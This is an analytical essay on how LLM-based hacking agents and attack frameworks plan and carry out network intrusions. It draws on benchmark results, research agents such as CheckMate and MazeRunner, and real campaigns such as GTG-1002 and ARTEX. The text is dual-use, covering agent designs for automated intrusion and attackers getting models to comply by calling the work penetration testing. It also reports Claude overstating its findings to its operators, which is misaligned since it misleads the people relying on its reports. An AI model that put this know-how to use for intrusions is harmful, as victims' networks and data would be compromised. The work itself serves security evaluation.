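OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, the April 2025 safety report for two reasoning models, describes both ranges. One imitates a small online retailer. The attacker starts on a computer inside the network and finds an unprotected server that the retailer uses to build and release software. That server holds an administrator's password for the online shop. The attacker logs in to the shop, uses a publicly known flaw to run commands on its web server, and finds credentials there that give access to sensitive data in the cloud. The other range has only two computers and is easier by design. The attacker finds a password in a readable file, uses it to enter the other computer, and exploits a faulty program there to gain administrator rights.

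Every model worked at a command line with standard hacking tools. OpenAI varied how much help it received:

| Help | Score | Online retailer | Two computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal and a login key | Any success in 12 attempts | No model succeeded | No model succeeded |
| A rough plan | Any success in 12 attempts | No model succeeded | No model succeeded |
| Part of the code for a solution | Success in a single attempt | o3 and o4-mini succeeded fairly reliably | o3 and o4-mini succeeded reliably, and o1 and o3-mini could also succeed |

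A model is much more likely to succeed at least once in 12 attempts than in a single attempt, so the code helped even more than the scores suggest. A model that scored zero could still succeed occasionally. OpenAI made 30 attempts per condition on the retailer and 16 on the smaller range. A model that succeeds about 10% of the time would have a 5% chance of failing all 30 attempts, and a model that succeeds 17% of the time would have the same chance of failing all 16.

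The plan helped the models, even though it left the success rate at zero and code raised it to a high level. OpenAI also recorded which milestones each model reached on the way to the goal, and o3 and o4-mini got considerably further through the retailer's network with the plan, which listed the important components and their rough order. They then got stuck at the point where the attacker has to run commands on the web server. The models therefore needed help with planning first and with execution later. A score that counts only complete attacks misses the first problem, and can make it look as if the models already knew what to do and just couldn't do it.

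The code may also have supplied some of the plan. A program that performs a step shows which flaw to use and where it is, whereas the rough plan left the model to find at least some of this itself. A model that gets stuck at the web server may have failed to find the flaw, or found it and written an exploit that didn't work. OpenAI didn't test the reverse condition, in which the model has working commands but no plan. The smaller range provides clearer evidence of an execution failure, because o4-mini reached every recorded milestone there without help and failed only to exploit the faulty program properly.

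Using someone else's code also took skill. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini struggled with the retailer even when they had the code, and didn't always read it properly. OpenAI says o3 and o4-mini did better because they stayed focused on the goal and correctly ran complex commands through the connection into the range. A true oracle executor would have removed that difficulty for all five models. The milestones also track progress only roughly, because OpenAI looked for them in the logs and left out some that were hard to detect.

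The models were also poor at tracking state. Irregular, a security company that tested o3 and o4-mini for OpenAI, saw them find information essential for getting further into a system and then completely ignore it. According to OpenAI's summary of the same tests, the models sometimes mistook a small setback for a serious failure and changed their whole strategy.

These results are from 2025. GPT-5's reasoning version did no better without help, according to its system card, as quoted by the company XBOW (2025). However, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that this later OpenAI model solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios in a different set of tests.

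### A planner that lists the possible steps

A plan can also come from software that works out the next steps as the attack proceeds. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes CheckMate, an agent that uses such software. Classical planning is an older branch of AI in which a program searches for a sequence of actions leading from a known starting point to a goal. It uses no language model and needs an exact description of every action.

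The planner keeps a set of facts, $F$, such as "this server runs this application". Each action $a$ has preconditions, the facts that must hold before anyone can use it, and effects, the facts that it makes true. The planner can use an action only when

$$\text{pre}(a) \subseteq F$$

and CheckMate then updates its facts to

$$F' = F \cup \text{eff}(a)$$

For example, examining a web server may establish which application it runs. Every stored exploit for that application requires this fact, so those with no other unmet requirements become available. An exploit that also requires a password stays unavailable until a password is among the facts. The planner can link many such steps without losing track of its progress because it checks each step against the facts rather than its memory of a long conversation.

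Traditional planners need to know the effects of every action in advance, but nobody knows what a scan will find until it has run. CheckMate marks such effects as unknown. When the action finishes, a language model turns the output into new facts, or a simple rule does so if the output has a fixed format. If the facts now allow a route to the goal, CheckMate follows it. Otherwise, the planner lists every currently possible step and the model picks one. The model then carries out the step using a prewritten command, with details such as the target's address already filled in.

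The model still decides what to try first, which is an important part of planning. CheckMate stores the options, checks their requirements and avoids repeating steps, so the model doesn't have to.

Wang and colleagues point out that a classical planner will always find a valid sequence of actions if one exists. That guarantee requires a list of every action the attack needs, with accurate preconditions and effects, as well as true and complete facts and enough time to search. On a real target, a language model may misread a scan and leave out the fact that would make the right exploit available. The planner will then never offer that exploit, however thoroughly it searches. CheckMate's published procedure declares the target unsolvable if no actions remain, but this shows only that the listed actions could not solve it given the recorded facts. The procedure also appears to add facts but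 never remove them, so a dropped connection could remain recorded as working.

Wang and colleagues tested CheckMate on 120 targets drawn at random from Vulhub, a public collection of vulnerable software, after disguising the targets' names. They scored each run by milestones, from finding the services on a machine to gaining administrator rights. CheckMate gained an ordinary user's access in 88% of its runs. The strongest other agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the model Sonnet 4.5. Wang and colleagues report that CheckMate improved on Claude Code's success by more than 20%, but they don't make clear whether they mean percentage points.

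On 20 tasks that both agents could solve, CheckMate averaged 7.75 minutes and $0.68 per task, less than half of Claude Code's time and cost. CheckMate was also more consistent in a test that repeated each task three times, succeeding in all three attempts at every task, while Claude Code did so for 75% of them.

In one run, CheckMate needed 3 steps to break into an old version of a messaging program, and Claude Code needed 26. Much of what looks like bad planning by Claude Code in this run began with a scan that failed because it lacked administrator permission. Running the scan again with that permission would have worked. Instead, the agent wrote its own scanning programs, which checked a few ports at a time and found the important one late. It then moved back and forth between possible attacks, leaving several unfinished.

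CheckMate had both the planner and the prewritten commands, so the comparison can't separate their effects. A version of Claude Code with the same commands and no planner would have shown how much each contributed. In the closest version tested, the agent could search a database describing more than 14,000 specialised tools and tests. In another, it was told to keep a structured plan in a file. All the versions broke into each of the 20 targets at least once. CheckMate was the cheapest and fastest, so the experiment supports the claim that it is more efficient, but provides little evidence on whether the planner makes more attacks possible.

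CheckMate's evaluation also provides little evidence about multi-host attacks, because each Vulhub target is a single vulnerable application and may offer no way to move to another machine. The planner might be more valuable on a large network, where an agent has more to remember, but a misread fact could also block the attack at more points.

In the Claude Code agent, the model and the scaffold (the software around the model) depended heavily on each other. Wang and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 with a different scaffold, and the Claude Code scaffold with OpenAI's o4-mini. Neither combination confirmed an exploitable weakness on any target, so adding up separate contributions from the model and the scaffold would make no sense here.

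### A formula for deciding when to give up

PentestGPT v2, the agent that Deng and colleagues built after coding their 200 failed runs, leaves more of the planning to the model. The model proposes lines of attack, or branches, and estimates how promising they are. Software then uses those estimates to decide which branch to pursue and whether to attack or look for more information. It calculates a difficulty score for each branch:

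$$\text{TDI} = 0.3\,\hat{H} + 0.3\,(1-E) + 0.2\,C + 0.2\,(1-S)$$

TDI stands for task difficulty index. Its four parts all run from 0 to 1:

- $\hat{H}$ is the expected number of remaining steps, compared with the other open branches;
- $E$ is the strength of the evidence, averaged over the steps so far, from 0.3 for a guess to 1 for something the agent has verified, such as a working password;
- $C$ is the share of the model's context window that is already full;
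- $S$ is the past success rate on the branch.

The model is bad at estimating the number of steps but better at comparing branches. In 50 logs, its estimates were off by 4.2 steps on average, a large error for an attack that takes 5 to 10. Its ranking of the branches agreed fairly well with the true order, with a correlation of 0.71. The formula therefore uses a relative figure.

Suppose the agent has used 20% of its context window and has two untried branches. On the shorter one, it has confirmed a flaw and has an exploit for it, so $\hat{H}=0$ and $E=0.8$. On the longer one, it has found only an open service, so $\hat{H}=1$ and $E=0.3$. If an untried branch starts with a success rate of 0.5, the shorter branch scores 0.20 and the longer one 0.65. PentestGPT v2 attacks when the score is below 0.3, looks for more information when it is above 0.6, and leaves the choice to the model in between.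 It would therefore attack on the shorter branch and look for more information on the longer one.

Failed attempts have surprisingly little effect on this score. Even if every attempt fails, $S$ can only fall from 0.5 towards 0, which adds at most 0.1. More of the pressure to leave a failing branch comes from the formula that chooses between branches:

$$\text{priority} = \phi + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{N_b}} - 0.5\,\text{TDI}$$

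Here $\phi$ is the branch's promise, $N$ is the number of actions taken so far and $N_b$ is the number taken on this branch. The middle term favours branches the agent has tried less often. Each failure replaces $\phi$ with $0.7\phi + 0.03$, so three failures in a row reduce a promise of 0.8 to 0.34.

The difficulty score still seems useful. When Deng and colleagues removed it from the priority formula, the agent completed 68.4% of its subtasks on a set of practice runs, compared with 73.8% at the setting they chose. But they used the same runs to choose that setting, which would make the difference look somewhat larger than it is.

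PentestGPT v2 drops a branch if its score stays above 0.8 after three attempts. But even the longest branch, with the weakest evidence and no successes, scores only 0.71 plus a fifth of $C$, so it can't exceed 0.8 until the context window is more than 45% full. The agent starts compressing its record at about 40%, so by this arithmetic it should seldom drop a branch. Yet Deng and colleagues report about four dropped branches per machine, so the software may differ from the published description.

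### What each part of PentestGPT v2 added

Two other parts support the difficulty score. A tool layer gives the model documented interfaces to 38 security tools, along with a searchable library of attack techniques. A memory keeps hosts, services, credentials, open connections and flaws in a database, and shows the model only what is relevant to the branch it is working on. Deng and colleagues began with GPT-5.2 at a plain command line and added the parts one at a time:

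| Version | XBOW tasks completed | Practice machines taken, of 13 | GOAD hosts taken, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line only | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With the tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With difficulty scores and branch selection | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With the memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

On the short XBOW tasks, tools added 14 points, more than any other single component, while planning and memory together added 17. On GOAD, tools alone made no difference, and planning and memory added one host each.

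Deng and colleagues added the parts in only one order, so adding the tools might have helped the agent capture another GOAD host if it had already had the memory. A difference of one host could also easily be luck, although the full system captured the same four hosts in all three of its trials.

Four of five hosts was twice as many as the best earlier agent took when Deng and colleagues ran it with the same models. They left out Cochise because it specialises in this kind of network. But GPT-5.2 with a plain command line matched the best of those agents by also taking two hosts, so most of the components in the earlier designs added little for this model.

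On the practice machines, PentestGPT v2 also explored more branches than the original PentestGPT (7.8 on average instead of 3.2) and changed direction sooner (after about 5 steps instead of 12). One machine where both agents obtained scrambled passwords shows why this might help. The original made 47 attempts to crack the passwords and tried nothing else, while PentestGPT v2 gave up on cracking and bypassed the login check. Its planner prompted the search for an alternative, but the technique came from its library, so planning alone doesn't explain the success.

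An agent that follows a rule to abandon difficult branches will sometimes abandon the right one. The only practice machine that PentestGPT v2 failed to compromise used a custom game protocol with no public documentation. The agent identified the service correctly, tried three times to trigger a fault in it, and dropped the branch. Its score could not be used to tell an impossible attack from one that nobody had written about.

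Deng and colleagues report that adding difficulty assessment reduced planning and state-tracking failures from 58% to 27% and left capability gaps unchanged. They give no table for this result and don't say what the percentages are shares of. The 58% and 27% can't both be shares of all failures in their respective experiments, because 27% and the original 42% for capability gaps add up to only 69%. Most likely, 31 of every 100 runs that had failed before now succeeded. If so, capability gaps made up 61% of the remaining failures, even though they were no more common than before.

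### A record of tasks and clues

The planner in *MazeRunner* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is itself a language model. The agent consists of a strategist that sets tasks, an executor that writes and runs the commands, and a reviewer that examines failures. All three share a database of tasks and clues. Each task lists the tasks it depends on, and each clue links to the task that produced it and to the tasks that might need it. If a login task fails permanently, software blocks the tasks that depend on it but keeps the clues.

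The reviewer diagnoses a failure much as a researcher classifying failures in a log would. It judges whether the line of attack is wrong, the executor made a local mistake, or an earlier step is missing. The strategist then drops the branch, tries a corrected version or adds the missing step.

Li and colleagues tested MazeRunner on ten machines that Hack The Box, a hacking-practice platform, released between February and April 2026. They compared it with Claude Code and PentestGPT v2, limited each run to 20 million tokens, and told the agents not to read published solutions. If an agent read one anyway, they counted only its progress up to that point.

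| Agent and model | Subtasks completed, of 149 | Machines with at least user access | Machines with administrator access |
|---|---|---|---|
| MazeRunner, Sonnet 4.5 | 71 | 6 | 2 |
| PentestGPT v2, Sonnet 4.5 | 54 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 51 | 2 | 0 |
| MazeRunner, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 59 | 4 | 1 |
| PentestGPT v2, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49 | 2 | 0 |

With Sonnet 4.5, MazeRunner completed 17 more subtasks than PentestGPT v2, but 7 of those came from one machine. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the difference was 4. Each figure seems to come from one run per machine, so chance could explain much of the smaller gap. On the two hardest machines, which involve Active Directory and most resemble a company network, MazeRunner with Sonnet 4.5 completed 5 of 43 subtasks, as many as PentestGPT v2.

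PentestGPT v2 did far worse here than in its developers' tests, where it compromised 12 of 13 practice machines. Li and colleagues say the agent had searched the web for other people's solutions in those tests. Finding solutions this way would inflate the totals more than the differences between versions in the ablation, provided every version could search equally well. The machines and models also differed between the two studies, so the searches may explain only part of the drop. Li and colleagues are promoting a rival system, and three of them also worked on CheckMate, but using newly released machines was a sensible precaution.

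Li and colleagues also tested MazeRunner with parts removed, using GPT-5.2 against five machines. The full agent completed 73.5% of the subtasks. Without the shared database it completed 58.8%, and without the reviewer it completed 51.5% and used over 80% more tokens. The drop without the database is fairly direct evidence of the value of state tracking. The reviewer is harder to classify because it corrects commands as well as plans. They chose machines that the full agent had already entered, which probably makes both parts look more valuable than they would on a fresh set.

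MazeRunner succeeded even though it wasted about the same share of its commands as the other agents. Li and colleagues counted commands as invalid if they were faulty, repetitive or far from the known solution. Across the ten machines with Sonnet 4.5, invalid commands made up 31% of MazeRunner's total, 32% of Claude Code's and 33% of PentestGPT v2's, but PentestGPT v2 issued nearly twice as many commands as either of the others. The agents differed more in how long they pursued their mistakes, and in whether they had another approach to try, than in how often they made them.

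### How better planning exposes failures of execution

Li and colleagues read the logs of every run that failed to gain administrator access and labelled the causes. Their percentages translate into these counts, with 20 runs for each agent, half with each model:

| | MazeRunner | Claude Code | PentestGPT v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained administrator access | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Failed, with a planning error | 5 | 11 | 13 |
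| Failed, having lost a clue | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Failed, having given up too early | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Failed, with code or an exploit that didn't work | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Failed to find necessary information | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A run can appear in more than one row. MazeRunner had far fewer planning errors and lost clues than the others, but more code failures, which appeared in 53% of its unsuccessful runs, compared with 25% for Claude Code and 37% for PentestGPT v2.

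MazeRunner could have produced that result without being worse at writing code. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts and fails to find a workable line of attack in 60. It tries an exploit in the other 40, and half of those fail. Execution then accounts for 20 of the 80 failures, or 25%. If better planning halves planning failures to 30, the agent tries an exploit in 70 attempts, and 35 of those fail. Execution now accounts for 35 of the 65 failures, or 54%, although the agent's exploits succeed at the same rate as before.

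Li and colleagues offer this explanation but caution that their experiment doesn't establish it. Testing it would require knowing how many runs got as far as trying an exploit, which they don't report. With only 20 runs per agent, the difference between nine code failures and seven is weak evidence on its own.

The same shift occurred within OpenAI's retailer range. Without help, o3 and o4-mini made little progress, but with a rough plan they reached the web server and failed there. On GOAD, PentestGPT v2 identified the right attack on the fifth host but ran out of tokens before carrying it out. In both cases, the agent had to plan fairly well before its trouble with execution became visible.

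In the invented example, better planning raises both the number and the share of execution failures, because more attempts get far enough to fail that way. Deng and colleagues, however, report that capability gaps stayed level while planning failures fell by more than half. That could happen if nearly every run that avoided a planning failure went on to succeed, perhaps because the necessary tools were already in place. It could also happen if the coders counted each group's failures against a different total, and there is no way to tell without the underlying counts.

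Better planning software doesn't get the model to the execution stage on every target. On one of the two hardest machines, MazeRunner spent most of its effort on common attacks and never tried the unusual one that would have worked. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to use familiar methods. The database only tracked attacks that the strategist proposed, so it couldn't supply the missing one.

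Changing the model and changing the agent affected different kinds of failure. Across all three agents, code or an exploit failed in 7 of the 28 unsuccessful runs with Sonnet 4.5 and in 14 of 28 with DeepSeek-V3.2. Planning errors were about equally common, at 14 for Sonnet and 15 for DeepSeek. Sonnet wrote better code but did not always finish the attack, because it stopped too early in 9 of its unsuccessful runs, compared with 3 of DeepSeek's.

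## Existing attack tools in place of the model's own commands

The most common problem in MazeRunner's unsuccessful runs was code that didn't work. Attackers who can't write a working exploit usually borrow one. Offensive frameworks, which are toolkits that package attack steps for reuse, have existed for more than twenty years. A model connected to such a framework would have to write much less code, but somebody would still have to decide where and how to use each tool.

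### What a framework does and what it leaves to the user

Metasploit is a collection of small programs called modules. Some look for weaknesses, some exploit a particular flaw in one product, and others act on a computer the attacker has already entered. The framework also keeps a connection open to each captured computer, so the attacker can keep sending it instructions. This would have helped the command-line agents on MHBench, which could not reliably control the computers they captured.

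A Metasploit user has to choose the target and then match what a scan found to one of the modules, which can be difficult when the scan names a product but not its exact version. Most modules also need settings, such as the target's address and the address the captured machine should connect back to. Metasploit handles an attack's syntax but not these details, much like the 19 small actions with which no model succeeded on MHBench.

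When a module fails, the user may learn only that no connection opened. The target's owner may have fixed the flaw, a firewall may have blocked the return connection, or one of the settings may be wrong. The user has to work out which before deciding whether to try again.

A reliable exploit makes that decision easier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a server has an even chance of being vulnerable, and that a model's home-made exploit works on 60% of vulnerable servers. If the exploit fails once, the chance that the server is vulnerable falls to

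$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5} \approx 29\%$$

With a tested exploit that works on 95% of vulnerable servers, the chance that a server is vulnerable after a failed attempt falls to about 5%. An attacker using that exploit can reasonably give up after one failure, while an attacker using a home-made one may still want to try again. Good tools can therefore improve planning as well as execution, if they are configured correctly.

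Language models can help match attack tools to targets. ITPro's *This DeepSeek-powered pen testing tool could be a Cobalt Strike successor* describes Villager, a 2025 program that connects the model DeepSeek v3 to the tools in Kali Linux, an operating system for penetration testers. If Villager finds that a website runs on WordPress, for example, it starts a WordPress scanner. People downloaded Villager more than 10,000 times within a few months, but downloads don't show how often it broke into a system.

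### Caldera on MHBench

Singer and colleagues also ran roughly the reverse of an oracle-planner test, with many prepared actions but no capable planner. They used MITRE Caldera, a tool security teams normally use to rehearse the behaviour of known attackers, to attack MHBench without a language model. Caldera chose from more than 1,000 actions by fixed rules. Even with its most exhaustive strategy, it made little progress and often attacked the Kali Linux computer from which it had started.

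The size of the list probably explains part of the failure. On a network of 50 hosts, 1,000 actions make 50,000 combinations of action and host, and trying each one once, at one per second, would take almost 14 hours. Some would also need repeating, because a login that fails at first may succeed after the attacker finds a password. A human attacker who recognises a database server can ignore most of the list, and deciding what to ignore is a large part of planning.

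A program that chose its actions at random won more than half its runs on Rigaki and colleagues' smaller network, because there were fewer actions to try.

The attacks on its own machine are less informative. At the start of an attack, the software controls only the attacker's machine, so a program that tries every available action will probably try some there. A simple rule could prevent this. Sonnet 3.5 also began one of its Incalmo runs with a pointless action on its own machine, but then moved on to the network.

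Caldera may have lacked suitable exploits as well as a planner. Many of its actions imitate what attackers do after they have broken in, whereas most MHBench networks require the attacker to break in first. Incalmo replaced both the planner and most of the actions, so comparing the two systems doesn't show which replacement mattered more. Incalmo kept Caldera's software for controlling captured hosts, which was good enough for an attack on 48 databases.

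A fairer test of planning would give Incalmo's five actions to a simple program that tries each one on every host it finds. The program might do quite well, since even small models succeeded on most of the networks with Incalmo. If the program matched the models, Incalmo's results would be due mostly to its actions and services, and little to any language model's planning.

### How much of a network a library covers

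The nine exploits in Incalmo's May 2025 library were enough for MHBench partly because many moves in MHBench's networks require only stolen credentials. Logging in to the 48 Equifax databases is one example.

Coverage matters more when an attack depends on several different flaws. If a library has a working exploit for a share $c$ of all flaws, and a route requires exploits for $k$ unrelated flaws, the chance that the library covers the whole route is

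$$c^k$$

A library that covers 80% of flaws would cover all three flaws on a route only 51% of the time. If the network had three such routes with no flaws in common, the library would fully cover at least one route 88% of the time. The model would have to find out which route its tools could complete, and might waste much effort on the others. This problem rarely arises on MHBench, where Incalmo's library covers the flaws.

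The score of a model with a library therefore depends on how well the library fits the network. MHBench has no Windows machines, so a library written for it didn't need Windows exploits. Incalmo with those nine exploits would probably do much worse on GOAD, whose hosts all run Windows, but the lower score wouldn't mean that the model plans worse. Adding a few exploits could also raise the score on GOAD without any change to the model.

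The later version of Incalmo can draw on Metasploit as well as its own library. This should widen its coverage considerably, but while Singer and colleagues could test their own exploits against the networks they had built, a general collection comes with no assurance that its exploits will work there. The model still chooses from five actions however large the collection grows, because Incalmo's software looks up the flaw and selects the exploit. An agent at a command line would have to search the collection itself, which could lead it to issue even more irrelevant commands.

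Some newer models depend less on a suitable library of attack tools. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two OpenAI models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that both broke into it in every completed run.

### GTG-1002

Real attackers can't rely on having a library built for their target. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how one group used general tools instead. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. In September 2025, Anthropic detected the group using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

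The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, such as network scanners, password crackers and programs for attacking databases. Most of its own programming went into connecting these tools to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving a model access to other software. Claude still wrote some code itself. In one example, it found a flaw that let an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf, then wrote and tested a custom exploit.

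Anthropic's account divides the work roughly as follows:

| Skill | The human operators | Claude | Other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Chose the targets, approved each escalation and settled which data to take | Chose what to examine and test within each phase | Moved the attack from one phase to the next |
| State tracking | Reviewed Claude's findings | Wrote files listing services, credentials and progress | Kept the state of the attack and combined results from different sessions |
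| Command-level execution | Did little, as far as Anthropic could see | Ran the tools and wrote some exploits | Carried out scans, password cracking and other standard tasks |

The boundary between the last two columns is uncertain. Anthropic describes Claude in one passage as dividing each attack into tasks for other copies of Claude, and in another as executing tasks while separate orchestration logic kept track of the attack. These descriptions could both be accurate if the group's software relied on Claude for some decisions and on fixed rules for others, but Anthropic doesn't say how many decisions came from each. The case therefore shows that models and ordinary tools can together carry out most of an intrusion, but it gives much weaker evidence about how well Claude planned.

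Anthropic estimates, from the speed and volume of requests, that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The figure therefore measures activity rather than how important each decision was. In the example with the custom exploit, Claude worked for one to four hours. A person spent 2 to 10 minutes, about 1% to 14% of the total time, reviewing its findings and giving the approval needed for the attack to go ahead.

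Claude also frequently overstated its findings. It sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that turned out not to work, or presented public information as an important discovery. A better library of exploits wouldn't solve this, because the model can still misreport a tool's correct result. If a false claim enters the record, the next stage of the attack may rely on access that doesn't exist. The operators had to check Claude's claims, which is a form of state tracking that a count of requests would barely reflect.

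Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. If the operators also typed commands themselves or used another company's model, that work would be missing from the estimate. Anthropic also doesn't explain why most of the roughly 30 attempted intrusions failed. Claude may have chosen badly, its exploits may not have worked, or Anthropic may have banned the accounts before the group had finished. Each would imply a different weakness, so a log of the failed attempts would be more useful here than more detail about the successful ones.

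### A campaign without exploits

In early 2026, a much less skilled attacker used AI to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries. According to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Threat Actor Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices in 55 Countries* (2026), Amazon's researchers saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls. The attacker looked for login pages exposed to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords. The settings stored on each captured firewall revealed more credentials and the layout of the network behind it. The attacker then took over Active Directory in several organisations.

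In this campaign, the attacker relied on commercial AI models to plan attacks, write tools and generate commands, and used a second model for help moving through one network. Amazon had unusually direct evidence, because the attacker had left AI-generated plans and source code on a publicly accessible server. But the plans don't show who chose among them or how often the attacker ignored the advice.

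When the attacker met a well-defended network, they moved on to an easier one, whereas an agent on MHBench has to get through the network the researchers give it. An attacker who succeeds against only 1% of targets can still capture 600 devices by trying 60,000. The number of victims is therefore poor evidence that the model could have handled a difficult network, with or without better tools.

### ARTEX

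By late 2026, criminals no longer had to build their own connection between model and tools. ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing, appeared on GitHub in July 2026. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained* (2026), the user supplies a target and an objective in ordinary language. ARTEX divides the objective into smaller tasks and assigns them to agents, which use existing security tools to carry them out. It has no language model of its own, so the user connects it to one from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

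The FBI warned on 13 November 2026 that the ARTEX framework lets people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). ARTEX is particularly effective against neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services. These systems are also the most likely to have known flaws and weak passwords, which ready-made tools can already exploit.

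The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX most often chose models from DeepSeek's Flash family, which are relatively cheap. This resembles the results with Incalmo, where small models did nearly as well as large ones once software wrote the commands. But the FBI's finding is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the FBI also attributes the choice to price and to how readily the models comply when a user describes an attack as penetration testing. Attackers might have succeeded more often with a stronger model and still preferred the cheaper one.

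IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) reports that the fastest intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. It also reports that attackers stole about 67,000 people's data from South Korean financial institutions that lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in.

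Reports on ARTEX sometimes count attempted break-ins as successful ones. In October 2026, attackers used stolen application identities to try to enter the Microsoft 365 accounts of organisations that used a ConnectWise backup service. They tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer environments, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026). The security company Huntress identified at least 162 that they had compromised, or about 7%, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's article, however, describes the attack as having enabled access to more than 2,250 environments. Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, or under 5%.

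Neither percentage is a reliable success rate, because investigators can miss a break-in and attackers can make attempts that nobody records. They are still more useful than a list of victims. Most published cases don't give the number of attempts, and a tool that failed on 19 of 20 targets could look very capable in a report about the twentieth. The percentages also don't show why attempts failed. A stolen identity that no longer works, for example, would stop an attack however well the model planned or wrote commands.

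### What the operators did

An attack can look autonomous when people have done much of the planning before it begins. Amazon was able to see some of this preparation in October and November 2026, because ARTEX agents sent requests to decoy servers that imitated services for using language models. The requests contained the agents' working records, including their instructions. In one campaign to steal keys for AI services, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the operators told the agents to:

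- work through countries in a fixed order;
- attack companies' live websites before personal projects;
- grade every stolen credential by whether it worked and what it could reach.

The first two instructions are planning decisions, and the third tells the agents how to track part of their state. A record of commands from a victim's network would contain none of these instructions, so an investigator might credit the model with choosing its targets well when the operators had given it the order in advance.

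The records contain the agents' own descriptions of what they had done, and Amazon couldn't verify the results that agents claimed on systems outside its monitoring. Claude's false claims in the GTG-1002 campaign are a good reason not to accept such descriptions without verification.

Investigators also can't always tell how an attack began. The security company Arctic Wolf studied intrusions in which attackers used AntiFox, a program based on ARTEX, to search captured web servers for passwords. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* reports that Arctic Wolf could not determine how the attackers had entered the servers. A person may have broken in by hand or bought the access from someone else. If so, AntiFox started with one of the hardest steps already done, like a model given part of the solution in a test.

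An attack is even harder to reconstruct when the attacker uses several tools together. The attacker who stole the South Korean data combined ARTEX with Claude Code. Anthropic could have seen the requests to Claude but not those that ARTEX sent to other companies' models. The victims could see what reached their networks but not which program or person had chosen it.

### An attack on a decoy

Recording the whole attack on a decoy avoids some of these difficulties. *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026), an article in the Czech technology magazine Computertrends, describes an attack on an Amazon decoy that offered visitors a set of unfamiliar tools. Within about a third of a second of reading the tools' descriptions, the attacker correctly used the one that returned fake cloud credentials. It tested the credentials within ten seconds, then opened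 a second connection to the machine. It carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error.

If the actions were independent, 94 in a row without an error would suggest a true error rate below about 3%. The command-line agents that Singer and colleagues studied in 2025 got between 6% and 41% of their relevant commands wrong, but that count included unsuitable settings as well as syntax errors. The decoy attacker could also make mistakes unrelated to syntax. It tried five ways of sending out the fake data, switching after each failure.

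About a quarter of the actions followed the previous one by less than half a second, while the longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the attacker changed strategy. This would fit a model that wrote commands quickly and spent longer deciding what to do after a setback. The timing can't show whether those decisions were good, and a pause may also mean that a person stepped in. Amazon has only moderate confidence that the attacker was an autonomous agent. It reasons that a person would have needed hours to understand the tools, and that a fixed script couldn't have used tools it had never encountered. Amazon's decoys record nearly two billion interactions a day, so an attack it chose to discuss publicly is unlikely to be typical.

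## Comparisons of older and newer models

The agent that attacked Amazon's decoy in 2026 made no syntax errors in 94 actions, while the command-line agents of 2025 often got their commands wrong. Language models had improved by then, and many of the newer ones are reasoning-trained. Such training might help with planning, because the model can compare several lines of attack before choosing one, or equally with execution, because it can check a command before running it. Tests of older and newer models on the same networks offer some evidence of these effects, although newer models also tend to write better code, know more about software flaws and take in longer records.

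### Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on the Equifax copy

In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Sonnet 4.5 had stolen data from the copy of the Equifax network with only a command line and the standard tools in Kali Linux. Anthropic compared this attack with two attempts by the older Sonnet 3.5, one with the same tools and one with Incalmo:

| Phase | Sonnet 3.5, command line | Sonnet 3.5, Incalmo | Sonnet 4.5, command line |
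|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the targets | Searched its own machine, then gave up | Requested one scan | Scanned a web server in about two minutes |
| Identifying the flaw | Never got this far | Left it to Incalmo | Recognised the application and remembered its flaw |
| Breaking in | Never got this far | Requested one move, and Incalmo supplied the exploit | Wrote an exploit that worked |
| Reaching the data | Never got this far | Took the data from all 48 databases | Went through the web server and took at least two files |

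Anthropic attributes the gap between the two models to knowledge of flaws and skill in writing exploits. It argues that Sonnet 3.5 already had the strategic reasoning the attack required, because the model succeeded once Incalmo handled the details.

Sonnet 3.5 failed at the command line long before it needed an exploit. It searched its own machine for passwords, got stuck trying to read local files, decided that its environment was too restricted and stopped. It never tried a basic scan of the target network, which is one of the easiest commands in the attack. This was a planning error, which Incalmo may have prevented by including a scan in its menu of five actions. Anthropic partly acknowledges this when it says that Sonnet 3.5 lacked strategic direction at the command line and gave up too early.

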